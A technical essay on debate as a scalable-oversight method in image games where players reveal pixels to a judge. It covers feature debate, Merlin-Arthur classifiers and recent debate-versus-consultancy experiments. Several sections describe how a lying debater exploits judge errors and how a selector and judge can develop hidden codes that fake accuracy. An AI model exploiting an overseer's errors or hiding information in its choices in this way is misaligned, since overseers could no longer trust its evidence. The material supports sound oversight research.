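D(m) = an ideal judge's score for m + this judge's error on m

A player gains as much from revealing pixels that exploit an error in the judge as from revealing good evidence. A lone advocate needs only one set of revealed pixels on which the error is large enough, while a debater needs an error that persists whatever pixels the opponent adds. This makes errors harder to exploit, but it still gives a player no reason to prefer good evidence to a useful error.

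What optimal players reveal also depends on the payoff. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* uses three scoring rules, and in each, one agent names a class and an opponent attacks it. Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent only has to lower the judge's score for that class, so it can reveal cells that make the picture ambiguous without supporting any rival class. Under the symmetric rule, the opponent also names a class before the reveals begin, and the payoff is the difference between the two scores. If every rival class would lose, the opponent's best move is to name the same class. The payoff is then zero whatever the cells show, so perfect players have no reason to reveal anything informative. The third rule avoids this problem by letting the opponent name its class after the final cell is revealed, so the first agent still needs to reveal cells that make its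 own class score highest. The 2018 game did not have this problem because the liar had to name a false digit.

### What a judge learns from random pixels

For a judge perfectly trained on random masks, like the ideal judge in the 5-against-6 game, D is the log-odds between the two digits given a random draw:

D(m) = log [P(true) × P(random draw gives m | true)] − log [P(lie) × P(random draw gives m | lie)]

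When players choose the pixels, the correct quantity is P(players choose m | class), which depends on what the players want and what else they could have shown. In a small enough example, one can calculate exactly the harm from using the formula for randomly drawn pixels instead.

### Ten cells

Suppose an image has 10 cells. Two support the true class, one supports the false class, and seven are neutral. The judge sees four cells, counts the support on each side and tosses a coin to break ties. Of the 210 possible sets of four cells, 98 favour the true class, 35 favour the false class and 77 tie. If the four cells are chosen at random, the judge is therefore right (98 + 38.5)/210 = 65% of the time.

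A lone advocate for the false class reveals the single cell on its side and three neutral ones, and wins 1–0 every time. An advocate for the true class wins 2–0. The judge agrees with whoever is speaking, so its verdict carries no information. (An agent that could choose its own class and wanted the largest margin would pick the true one, so the danger here comes from assigning an advocate to the lie.)

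When two debaters reveal two cells each, the honest player shows both cells that support the true class, and the liar shows the one cell that supports its own class and a neutral one. The true class wins 2–1 no matter who starts. Accuracy rises from 65% to 100% with the same judge and the same number of cells as before.

The judge has good reason to count. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and every image has two cells for its own class and one for the other. Counting is then the best possible rule for random cells. A mask with one B cell and three neutral cells turns up in 70 of 210 draws from a B image and 35 of 210 draws from an A image, so the judge rightly favours B by 2 to 1. But if an advocate for B chose those same four cells, the image must be an A, because an advocate who had two B cells would have shown both.

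A judge trained on the advocate's masks would learn to require two cells, and the advocate could then never win by lying. In this example, debate is much better than a lone advocate only while the judge's assumption about how the revealed cells were chosen is wrong.

### Counts that defeat the honest player

A small change is enough to make debate fail. Suppose three cells favor the true class, two favor the false class, and five are neutral. Each debater reveals two cells, so the score is tied 2–2 and a coin flip decides. The third cell for the true class, which would have broken the tie, stays hidden. Revealing four random cells would do better, with the true class winning 62% of the time.

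If all cells count equally, the side with more of them can at least force a tie, but this isn't guaranteed when some cells count more than others. Suppose four cells give the true class one point each and a single cell gives the false class three. The true class leads 4–3 on the whole image, but the liar always wins the debate 3–2.

| Support for the true class | Support for the false class | Neutral cells | Judge right on four random cells | Judge right with an advocate for the lie | Judge right after debate |
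|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 1 cell | 7 | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 cells | 2 cells | 5 | 62% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 cells | 1 cell worth 3 points | 5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the honest player would win with four cells per side. Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for debates in words, where a strong case may consist of several weak points. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Pixel players cannot do this, so they would find it hard to defend a digit that is recognisable from its overall shape but not from any single stroke.

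### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey generalized the digit game into a model they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of each pixel. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. For example, f could be the probability that the image is a 5.

Both debaters see the world, and each picks an answer, a₁ or a₂. A random choice decides who starts. They then alternate until each has revealed N features, and the judge forms its expectation f̂ of the answer given what it has seen. The first debater receives

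u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the other receives the negative of this, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins. The model leaves out lies about individual features, because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

This judge has the correct prior probability for every possible world and updates without error, except that it ignores the fact that the players selected the revealed features. A judge trained on random masks does the same. Quirks of neural networks therefore cannot explain why debate fails in this model when it does.

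Under perfect play, the judge's final belief can depend on whether the player who wants it high moves first or second. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval between these two beliefs. The worst error in a given world is therefore the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play gives the true answer in every world that can occur.

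It is therefore a warning sign if swapping the order of play changes the outcome a lot, because the interval is then wide and the worst error is at least half its width. The 2018 game without precommitment looks poor by this test, since order moved the win rate by 14 to 17 points. The comparison is loose, though, because a win rate is not a belief. A small effect of order proves little, because in the last row of the table above the lie always wins even though order makes no difference.

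### When the truth wins

If f depends on no more than N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone and nothing the opponent adds can change the result. The judge ignores how the features were selected, but this does no harm here because all the relevant ones are revealed. The six-pixel game rarely meets this condition, since three pixels are rarely enough to determine the digit.

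A more realistic case has features that are independent of one another once the class is known. Each feature then has a fixed weight,

weight of feature j = log [P(feature j | class A) / P(feature j | class B)]

and the weights add up. Features with positive weights form a pile for A, and those with negative weights form a pile for B. Each player works through its own pile from the strongest item down:

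final log-odds = prior log-odds + top N weights for A − top N weights for B

The order in which the players reveal pixels doesn't matter, and there is one optimal answer. The judge's error, in log-odds, is the unrevealed evidence for one side minus the unrevealed evidence for the other. The ten-cell examples work the same way, with points in place of log-odds. In the last example, the honest player leaves two points unshown and the liar leaves none, so the judge ends at −1, while the whole image would have given +1.

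So for a judge of this kind, theory predicts that the honest player will reveal the pixels that best separate the true digit from this lie. A pixel that is never inked in the rival digit has unlimited weight and should come first. Spiegler, in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, finds a similar imbalance in an economic model of debates over several issues, where arguments against an alternative affect the outcome more than arguments for one.

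Because players reveal their strongest features first, none of a player's unrevealed features weighs more than the last one that player revealed. Kovařík and Carey use this to limit how far the hidden features could move the verdict. With K relevant features and N reveals per player, the limit is K − 2N times the weight of the last feature revealed (the larger weight, if the two players' last features differ). In a digit with 100 inked pixels, six reveals leave 94 hidden, so the limit is 94 times that weight, and many faint hidden pixels could easily outweigh the few strong ones revealed.

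Real pixels are not independent, because pens draw continuous strokes. Ink at one spot makes ink next to it likely, so a second pixel from the same stroke adds less information than the first. This may partly explain why moving second still helped by about three points with precommitment in 2018, even though the independent model predicts no effect. Imperfect search could also explain it.

Kovařík and Carey have another favourable result for questions in which the features become steadily less important. Suppose that f can vary by at most L, that feature i can change it by at most L/2ⁱ, and that each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, which is L/8 after nine rounds. The result applies only if the same ranking of features holds for every world. Handwritten digits have no such ranking, since the pixels that separate a 5 from a 6 are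 not those that separate a 4 from a 9.

### When it does not

The first guarantee no longer holds once f depends on N + 1 features, one more than a single player can show. The error can then reach 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages one half over all worlds. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of problematic question.

In an unfair question, the true answer takes more evidence to prove than to doubt. Suppose the true answer is "yes" only if all of K features are switched on. The honest player has to reveal all K, while the liar only has to avoid revealing any. Claims about complete outlines are unfair in this way, since showing that a loop is closed requires revealing ink all the way around it, which takes more than three pixels.

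In unstable questions, the last feature can always reverse the answer. Kovařík and Carey's example is parity, the question of whether the number of switched-on features is odd or even. If each feature is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's belief stays at one half until it has seen every feature. If features are usually off, the judge becomes confident and then changes its mind each time a player reveals one that is on. A judge with the right expectations would show this second pattern only in an unusual world, but Kovařík and Carey warn that it could be normal for a biased judge.

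The liar can waste rounds by revealing distracting evidence. Suppose one unlikely feature would make the true answer false unless a second, equally unlikely feature cancels its effect, and this world has both. When the liar reveals the first feature, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero. The honest player has to use a turn to reveal the second, which returns the debate to where it was, with one round fewer left. If a question has many such pairs, the liar can use up the whole debate this way. Kovařík and Carey also describe a version in which it takes several features to cancel each one the liar reveals. In such debates, every revealed feature is genuine and relevant, but their effects cancel out, and the features that decide the answer stay hidden.

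### Five facts and two arguments

Economists had studied debates with limited evidence well before 2018. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a listener who must decide between two outcomes. Each of five equally weighted facts favours one outcome, and the right outcome is the one that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five facts. They can't lie, and each can show only facts in its own favour. The listener has time for only two arguments in total, and announces in advance which arguments will win.

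Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible patterns of facts lead a rule to the wrong outcome. If one debater speaks and any two favourable facts are enough to win, there are 10 mistakes. A better rule requires two favourable facts from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. Anyone with three favourable facts has such a pair, but many speakers with only two do not. This reduces the mistakes to four, the fewest possible with a single speaker.

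If both debaters speak at once, the minimum is five. If one argues and the other replies, it is three, and this rule achieves it:

| The first debater shows fact | The second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A listener who took the arguments literally would hear one fact on each side and learn almost nothing. Tossing a coin at every tie would produce 15 mistakes on average. The rule in the table works because the listener treats a failure to give the required reply as an admission. If the second debater answers fact 1 with fact 4, the listener concludes that fact 2 also favours the first debater.

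People seem to reason this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 Tel Aviv University students how best to answer evidence that education had worsened in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another question, a rival quoted Tuesday's report on two television channels, and 69% of 58 students preferred to reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's. The samples are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the idea needs more experiments. Their later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, starts from the same observation, that people in a debate often mean more than they literally say.

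Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a result by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) for a single speaker who can show one of several equally reliable signals. The listener does best to put the signals in a fixed order and, if the speaker shows the fifth, for example, to infer that the first four were bad.

The five facts are equally informative, but the best rule counts only some replies, so debaters will show whichever facts help them win under that rule. In a pixel debate, the revealed pixels could therefore cluster in parts of an image even when the evidence is spread evenly and the judge has no errors to exploit. The 2018 judge could not use a rule like the one in the table, because it receives a set of pixels with no record of who revealed which.

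Adding a second debater also helps only modestly, reducing the mistakes from four to three when each setup uses its best rules. Much of the improvement over literal listening comes from the listener knowing that the speakers are selective.

### Adding claims

Glazer and Rubinstein mention a simple way to remove the remaining mistakes. One debater names three facts that it says are in its favour, and the other wins only by showing that one of them is not. The listener checks a single fact and always gets the right outcome. This works because the debaters may now make claims as well as show evidence.

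Kovařík and Carey see the lack of such claims as a major limitation of their model. In their illustration, one debater says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. The debaters argue about smaller and smaller details until the dispute depends on the colour of one pixel, which the judge inspects. That pixel might be quite uninformative without the claims that led to it.

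Letting debaters make claims also solves the parity problem. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a black-and-white image of 784 pixels has an odd number of white pixels. Each debater states the parity of each half. They must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again, and after at most ten divisions they disagree about a single pixel. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. It is an example of their theorem that debate with perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

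Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They treat a question as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer from the input. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other points to a gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate it is, then the gate's output and its two inputs:

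bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a circuit of a billion gates, this comes to 33 bits, fewer than the 48 bits used to store the brightness of six grey pixels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any question an efficient debate can decide needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and that a question depending on every input bit needs at least about that many. For 784 black-or-white pixels, the minimum is 10 bits.

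These guarantees assume that the debaters can find any error, that the judge never misreads a gate, and that a circuit defines the right answer. Nobody has such a circuit for "what people would call a 5". The nearest substitute is an accurate full-image classifier, and the debate would then establish only what that classifier outputs. The disputed gate could be deep inside the computation, far from any pixel, so the debate could settle the label reliably without showing which part of the image makes it a 5.

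Players who can only reveal pixels leave all the reasoning to the judge. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* argues that a judge with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by this, since it could itself work out the best arguments from the evidence. The 2018 judge is a small network that can't do this. Apart from the two labels, the players make no claims that could explain what a pixel shows, so the judge's training on random masks alone determines how each pixel affects it.

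## Guarantees that chosen pixels carry class information

Training the judge on the players' own masks would let it account for how they select pixels, but would also let the judge and a helpful player develop a code.

Suppose every photograph in a collection shows either a boat or an island, along with sea and sky. A selector that knows the label shows the judge a patch of sea if the photograph shows a boat, and a patch of sky if it shows an island. If the selector and judge train together, the judge learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and it makes no mistakes. Turan, in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, compares the probability that sea indicates a boat in the patches and in the original photographs. It is 1 among the patches the judge receives but 0.5 among the original photographs, so the sea itself carries no information about the class,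 and all of the judge's accuracy comes from the selector's choice of patch.

### Codes in selected evidence

A feature z is a set of revealed pixels together with their values, and entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. A judge can be accurate whenever H(class | the selector chose z) is low, but the pixels themselves carry class information only if H(class | the image contains z) is low.

*Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two job candidates who both know the programming languages C++ and PHP and differ only in gender. The employer accepts the woman and rejects the man. A selector then highlights C++ for her and PHP for him. A new classifier trained on the highlighted skills would predict both decisions correctly, even though the candidates have the same skills. Carter and colleagues' retraining test therefore can't detect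 when a selector that knows the label encodes it in its choice of features.

Several groups had tried to prevent such codes by adding an opponent. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues (2019) sent the selected words of a text to a cooperating classifier and the remaining words to a second classifier that also tried to predict the class. The selector had to keep the second classifier from doing better than chance, so it could not omit the informative words and rely on a code. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In their example of four film reviews, the selector uses the word "The" to signal that the meaning of "good" or "bad" is reversed. Every selected feature appears once in each class, and so does every unselected one, yet the cooperating classifier is always right and the other can only guess.

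In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues (2019) used two selectors for each class, one for texts from the class and one for texts from outside it. Both are trained to make their selections look like evidence for the class. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues (2021) found that a verifier can learn robust rules even against a prover trained to persuade it of arbitrary answers. Their analysis of when the prover and verifier have no reason to change strategy assumes strategies that never fail, which a handful of pixels will rarely allow.

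Later work on explanations calls such codes "encoding". Jethani and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a selector trained jointly with a classifier can encode the prediction in its choice of features. They proposed scoring selections with a separate classifier trained on random subsets of features, which is very close to how Irving and colleagues trained the 2018 judge. Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as a dependence between the label and the choice of features that remains even when the values of those features are known.

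### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues' game takes its names from the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory. Merlin sees an image and selects a few pixels to convince Arthur, the judge, of the true class. Morgana selects pixels to convince Arthur of a wrong class. Arthur receives one selection at a time, isn't told which player made it, and may answer "don't know". But in a debate, the judge receives both players' pixels in one mask.

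The sea-and-sky code fails in this game because Morgana can show Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat, and he will answer "island". Arthur can avoid this by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, but then the code no longer helps Merlin. Merlin does better to show something that appears only in pictures of boats, such as a hull.

For two classes, three quantities describe how well the players do:

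completeness = 1 − ε_c, where ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the true class from Merlin's pixels

soundness = 1 − ε_s, where ε_s is how often Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's pixels

precision of z = P(another image has the same class | it also contains z)

Each error rate is taken from the class where it is higher. A "don't know" answer counts against completeness but not against soundness. If the two classes are equally common, a precision of 0.5 means the pixels carry no class information, and a precision of 1 means they determine the class.

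Average precision is the mean precision of the features that Merlin selects. If it is 0.99, at least nine in ten of those features have a precision of 0.9 or more. Measuring average precision directly requires knowing which other images contain the same pixels, but in most collections of photographs, a feature large enough to indicate the class will never appear twice. Completeness and soundness can be measured with only a labelled test set, so Wäldchen and colleagues try to infer average precision from them.

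Their min-max theorem starts from a fixed strategy for Merlin and the best possible play by the other two:

ε_M = min over Arthur of max over Morgana of P(Arthur fails on Merlin's pixels, or names the wrong class from Morgana's)

The theorem states that Merlin's features determine the class exactly on a subset containing at least a share 1 − ε_M of the dataset. This subset consists of the images on which Arthur makes neither kind of mistake. Suppose Merlin shows a feature from a boat image in the subset, and the same feature also appears in an island image in the subset. Arthur answers "boat" to that feature, so Morgana could use it to make him misclassify the island image, which therefore could not be in the subset.

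### Fish and fruit

It would be simpler to have a guarantee for the whole dataset, such as an average precision of at least 1 − ε_M. Wäldchen and colleagues show with 14 images why this doesn't hold:

| Class | Six images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works on 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two crowded ones, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. Yet each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so every feature has a precision of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. With 99 kinds each of fish and fruit instead of six, Arthur would be right 99% of the time, and the features would still carry no information about the class.

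The min-max theorem still holds, because the fish and fruit determine the class once the two crowded images are removed. Those two images make up only a seventh of the data, but they contain every feature that Merlin uses.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this quirk asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ. Among the class A images that contain any fish, a given fish appears in one out of six. Among the class B images that contain any fish, it appears in all of them, since there is only one:

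κ = 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6

The general definition looks for the set of features with the largest average ratio of this kind. With κ included, they can bound average precision over the whole dataset:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. The number α compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on images that contain a feature Merlin could use. If κ, α and B are all 1 and both error rates are 5%, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 90%. For the fish and fruit, it guarantees only 36%, which is correct but useless. Someone who assumed κ = 1 because they didn't know about the crowded images would calculate a guarantee of 71%, well above the true precision of 50%.

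### What the bound leaves open

Nobody can calculate κ for most real datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the number of features in a single image, but that number is often very large. An MNIST image, for example, contains 625 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If κ were that large, Morgana would have to fool Arthur on fewer than about one image in 5,600 for the formula to guarantee 90% precision, even with perfect completeness. Allowing any six pixels to be chosen makes this requirement far stricter, because each image then contains many more features.

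They expect κ to be close to 1 in practice because Merlin and Arthur have to learn a strategy on training images that also works on test images. This rules out intricate sets of pixels that happen to be distributed conveniently in the training data. They also conjecture that if κ is hard to calculate, it is hard for the players to exploit. The first argument is more convincing, and it is also a reason to be careful with players that search afresh on each test image, as the 2018 players do.

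The number α raises a similar problem, because Morgana may be unable to find features that exist. In one constructed example, each class A image has k lit pixels whose values add up to a fixed total, and a counterpart in class B contains the same k pixels among many other lit pixels. Merlin shows all k pixels for class A and any k + 1 lit pixels for class B, so Arthur can always classify correctly by checking the total or the count. To fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find k pixels with the right total in a class B image, and no efficient general method for doing this is known. Soundness therefore appears perfect even though the k pixels occur equally often in both classes.

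Even a region with a precision of 1 need not define the class, because precision concerns only the images in the dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of water, which predicts boats in a standard collection of boat photographs but would not in the world at large. The theorem can rule out codes whose pixels carry no class information, but it can't distinguish a stroke that people would recognize as a sign of the class from a statistical clue that means nothing to them.

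### The counterexample to debate

Wäldchen and colleagues describe Irving and colleagues' debate as the work closest in spirit to theirs, and ask whether the same kind of guarantee would hold for it. They answer with a ring of images in which each neighbouring pair shares one feature. With six images, it looks like this:

| Image | Class | Features in the image | Merlin shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | f, a | f |
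| 2 | B | a, b | a |
| 3 | A | b, c | b |
| 4 | B | c, d | c |
| 5 | A | d, e | d |
| 6 | B | e, f | e |

Each feature appears once in each class, so none of them carries class information by itself. But suppose Arthur treats feature a alone as a sign of image 2, feature b alone as a sign of image 3, and so on round the ring. For image 2, Merlin shows a. If Morgana repeats a or shows nothing, Arthur still answers B. If she shows b instead, only image 2 contains both features, so Arthur answers B again. The same reasoning applies to every image, so Arthur is always right, whatever Morgana does.

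The code fails if Arthur has to judge Morgana's feature alone. When she shows b from image 2, Arthur mistakes it for image 3 and answers A, and she can fool him the same way on all six images. The lowest error rate Merlin and Arthur can achieve under those rules is one third for both completeness and soundness. In this ring κ is 2, and the formula guarantees a precision of only 1/6, below the true value of 1/2.

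So a debate judge can be perfectly accurate and never fooled by the liar even when the honest player's pixels carry no information about the class. A guarantee for debate would require extra conditions on the judge or the data that rule out rings like this one.

### A judge fixed in advance

The judge in the ring must read a lone a as image 2, never as image 1. Training on random masks does not teach this, because a comes from each image equally often. An ideal judge trained this way and then frozen would be undecided after seeing only a and certain after seeing both a and b, so Merlin could not use the code.

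Another difference is that the 2018 game does not let a player reveal a pixel that is already visible, so in a ring with two reveals, both features would always be shown. The judge would then name the right image for a good reason, since the two features together identify it. The counterexample works only if Morgana can withhold the second feature.

It therefore doesn't apply as it stands to the 2018 experiment, but a frozen network can have unintended biases. Suppose that the judge, instead of being undecided about a lone feature, leans towards one of its two images arbitrarily, as if the direction had been set at random for each feature during training. The honest player moves first and picks whichever of the two features makes the judge lean towards the correct image, if there is one. The liar's best reply, if the rules allow it, is to add nothing. The honest player then wins on three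 images out of four, on average, compared with one in two for a randomly chosen feature. The judge's accuracy has risen by 25 percentage points, even though no feature that decided a game carried any class information.

Freezing the judge prevents it from learning a code with the honest player. The honest player can still exploit the judge in favour of the truth by searching for accidental codes, which are pixels that happen to lead the judge to the correct class without being evidence for it.

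The precision bound doesn't depend on how Arthur learned, so in principle it also covers a frozen judge. Applying it would require adding a threshold below which the judge answers "don't know", letting each player choose a whole mask alone, and measuring the two error rates. The published win rates can't replace these measurements because both players contributed to the masks. Soundness might well be poor. In the earlier ten-cell example, a lone advocate for the lie convinced the judge every time, which means an ε_s of 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing useful.

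### Results on digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their game on MNIST with a small convolutional network as Arthur. They first trained it on whole digits, then alternated between masked and whole ones. Merlin and Morgana were either optimisers that searched for the best mask for each image or networks that predicted one. Arthur's training loss weighted errors on Morgana's masks three times as heavily as errors on Merlin's.

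Hidden pixels had a grey value of 0.3 instead of zero, so Arthur could tell them from revealed black pixels. Because the players could also choose any pixel, Merlin could use blank areas as evidence. The 2018 game prevents this by letting players reveal only nonzero pixels.

To look for codes, they trained Merlin and Arthur on the digits 1 to 5 without Morgana. Arthur's error rate stayed low when the masks were small, even though the revealed pixels left a lot of uncertainty about the class. They calculated the least amount of information that must have come from the choice of mask:

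coded information ≥ H(class | the image contains z) − [H_b(P_e) + P_e × log₂ 4]

P_e is Arthur's error rate, H_b(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and 4 is the number of wrong digits. The bracket is the most uncertainty that can remain at that error rate. For an error rate of 5%, it is 0.39 bits. If the pixels alone left 1.5 bits of uncertainty (an invented figure), at least 1.1 bits of information would have to come from a code.

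Adding Morgana reduced this quantity to zero even for small masks, as long as ε_s was below 5%. Arthur then made more errors when the masks were small, as expected if the earlier accuracy had depended on a code. Merlin's choices also became more informative. Wäldchen and colleagues show one mask from a 4 that matches 13 MNIST images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 that matches 16 images, all 2s. Thirteen matches are too few to rule out that up to a fifth of all such images would be other digits, but a feature with no class information would almost never match 13 images of the same digit.

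They compared measured precision with the bound for two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, assuming that κ and α are about 1. For larger masks, the bound was close to the measured precision, and completeness and soundness varied little over ten training runs. For very small masks, the bound fell far below the measured precision and the runs differed widely. With so few pixels, Arthur tended to answer "don't know" for one of the two digits. Because completeness is measured on the worse class, the bound is then low even if the features for the other digit are precise.

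The match for larger masks supports the assumption about κ and α, but only for two easy pairs of digits and these players. The six-pixel debate uses small masks, for which the theory is least informative. It also has ten classes, which require larger masks for the same precision.

A second experiment used United States census records, with the entries in each record as features. Arthur had to predict a person's sex, and a penalty discouraged Merlin from showing the sex entry. When soundness counted in training, Merlin showed it anyway. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin relied mostly on the entry for family relationship, and Arthur was right 71% of the time. Morgana thus pushed Merlin towards evidence that correlates with the answer, including family relationship as a proxy for sex.

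### From pixels to concepts

Extending the method to more complicated images has proved difficult. Turan trained it to recognise the digit 1 in photographs of house numbers, and reported the preliminary result that the selected pixels fell mostly where the digit was. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the pixel version on larger collections and introduces a version that selects concepts from a list. For photographs, a pretrained model scores how well the image matches each phrase in a fixed vocabulary, and Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores to show Arthur.

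| Images | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 76.0% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (computer-drawn objects, 3 classes) | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100% | 97.9% |

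The pixel version's high soundness on photographs means little, because Arthur could reach 100% by answering "don't know" to everything. The concept version does much better, but it doesn't show whether particular pixels carry class information. The pretrained model calculates each concept's score from the whole photograph, so a selected concept need not correspond to any particular region.

Turan and colleagues extend the bound to many classes by asking, for each class, whether the image belongs to it. With 100 equally common classes, always answering "no" is right 99% of the time, so their formula guarantees no information until average precision passes 99%. They also state that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for the method, not as something their experiments measure.

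Turan and colleagues' tests with misleading training data show that high soundness does not rule out reliance on an irrelevant feature. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, an irrelevant attribute of the objects goes with a class in the training images but not in the test images. The concept version scored 99.4% on images with this shortcut and 94.2% on images without it, where an ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts scored 95.0%. After 105 training images without the shortcut were added, the concept version scored 97.1% and the ordinary classifier 94.8%. Morgana can expose a misleading feature only if the training data include images in which it appears with the wrong class.

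## Experiments that change the judge or remove the opponent

The most direct way to find out what an opponent contributes is to play the same game without one. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this comparison, which Irving and colleagues did not try in 2018. It also varies how hard the players search and whether the judge has learned how players choose. In its game, the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, and the first agent chooses which class to defend.

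### A single advocate

In consultancy, one agent names a class and picks all the evidence for it. Ordinary training against a judge is similar, since the model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highest, so consultancy is the natural baseline for debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael traces the comparison to experiments with human debaters, for which the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges who had not read the story being debated did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate between language models can also beat consultancy when the debaters cite passages from a text hidden from the judge, but the gains are smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. An image can be hidden from the judge too, so one might expect debate to do well on it.

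*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that some comparisons assign the agents their positions, so a consultant may have to defend a false answer however obvious the true one is. *When does debate help a weak judge?* instead uses "open consultancy", in which an agent defends an answer it produced itself. The 36-cell game is closer to open consultancy, because its consultant tries every combination of class and mask and picks the one the judge scores highest. The consultant has no preference for the truth, so it is honest only when the highest-scoring combination includes the true class.

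### Exact play on six sets of images

A computer can try all 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36. The experimenters trained a small convolutional judge on random masks, froze it, and recorded its output for every mask of each of the 10,000 test images. They could then calculate perfect play from these records, without the search noise that complicates the 2018 results and the AI Safety Camp replication.

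Write P_c(m) for the probability that the judge gives to class c when it sees mask m. The experiment compares three ways of settling on a class:

consultancy: the class with the largest value of [max over m of P_c(m)]

debate: the class with the largest value of [max over a of min over b of P_c(a and b together)]

random-mask ensemble: the class with the largest value of [average over m of P_c(m)]

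In the formula for the two-turn debate, a is a pair of cells that the first agent reveals, and b is the pair that the opponent adds. In the four-turn version, the players take turns revealing single cells. All debates before a frozen judge use the asymmetric rule, under which the opponent only tries to lower the score of the first agent's class. In the ensemble, nobody selects evidence.

The experimenters treat selection accuracy as the main result because they see debate as a way to train the first agent, whose answers people would later use directly. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* sets the same priority, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) calls judge accuracy the wrong metric from an alignment perspective. Judge accuracy is at least as important as selection accuracy for the question of what the revealed pixels show, since it depends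 on the cells the judge receives.

The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each collection appears once in its original form and once after whitening, a transformation that removes the simplest statistical differences between classes. For an image x of class c, it is roughly

whitened x = C_c^(−1/2) × (x − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average image of the class, and C_c is its covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Some pixels never vary, so the experimenters adjust C_c slightly to make the calculation possible. Afterwards, every class has the same average image, and no two pixels are correlated within any class. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels can then do no better than chance (10%). Any remaining clues must involve more complicated patterns.

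The whitening formula uses each image's true class, on test images as well as training images, so it can leave traces of the label in the picture. The results suggest that it does. A classifier that sees whole images of clothing gets 90.5% right before whitening and 97.0% after it, although a transformation that ignored the label could not add information about the class. An informative cell in a whitened image may therefore reflect the transformation rather than the clothing.

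### What the frozen judge rewards

| Images | Full-image classifier | Judge on one random mask | Random-mask ensemble | Consultancy | Debate, 2 turns | Debate, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
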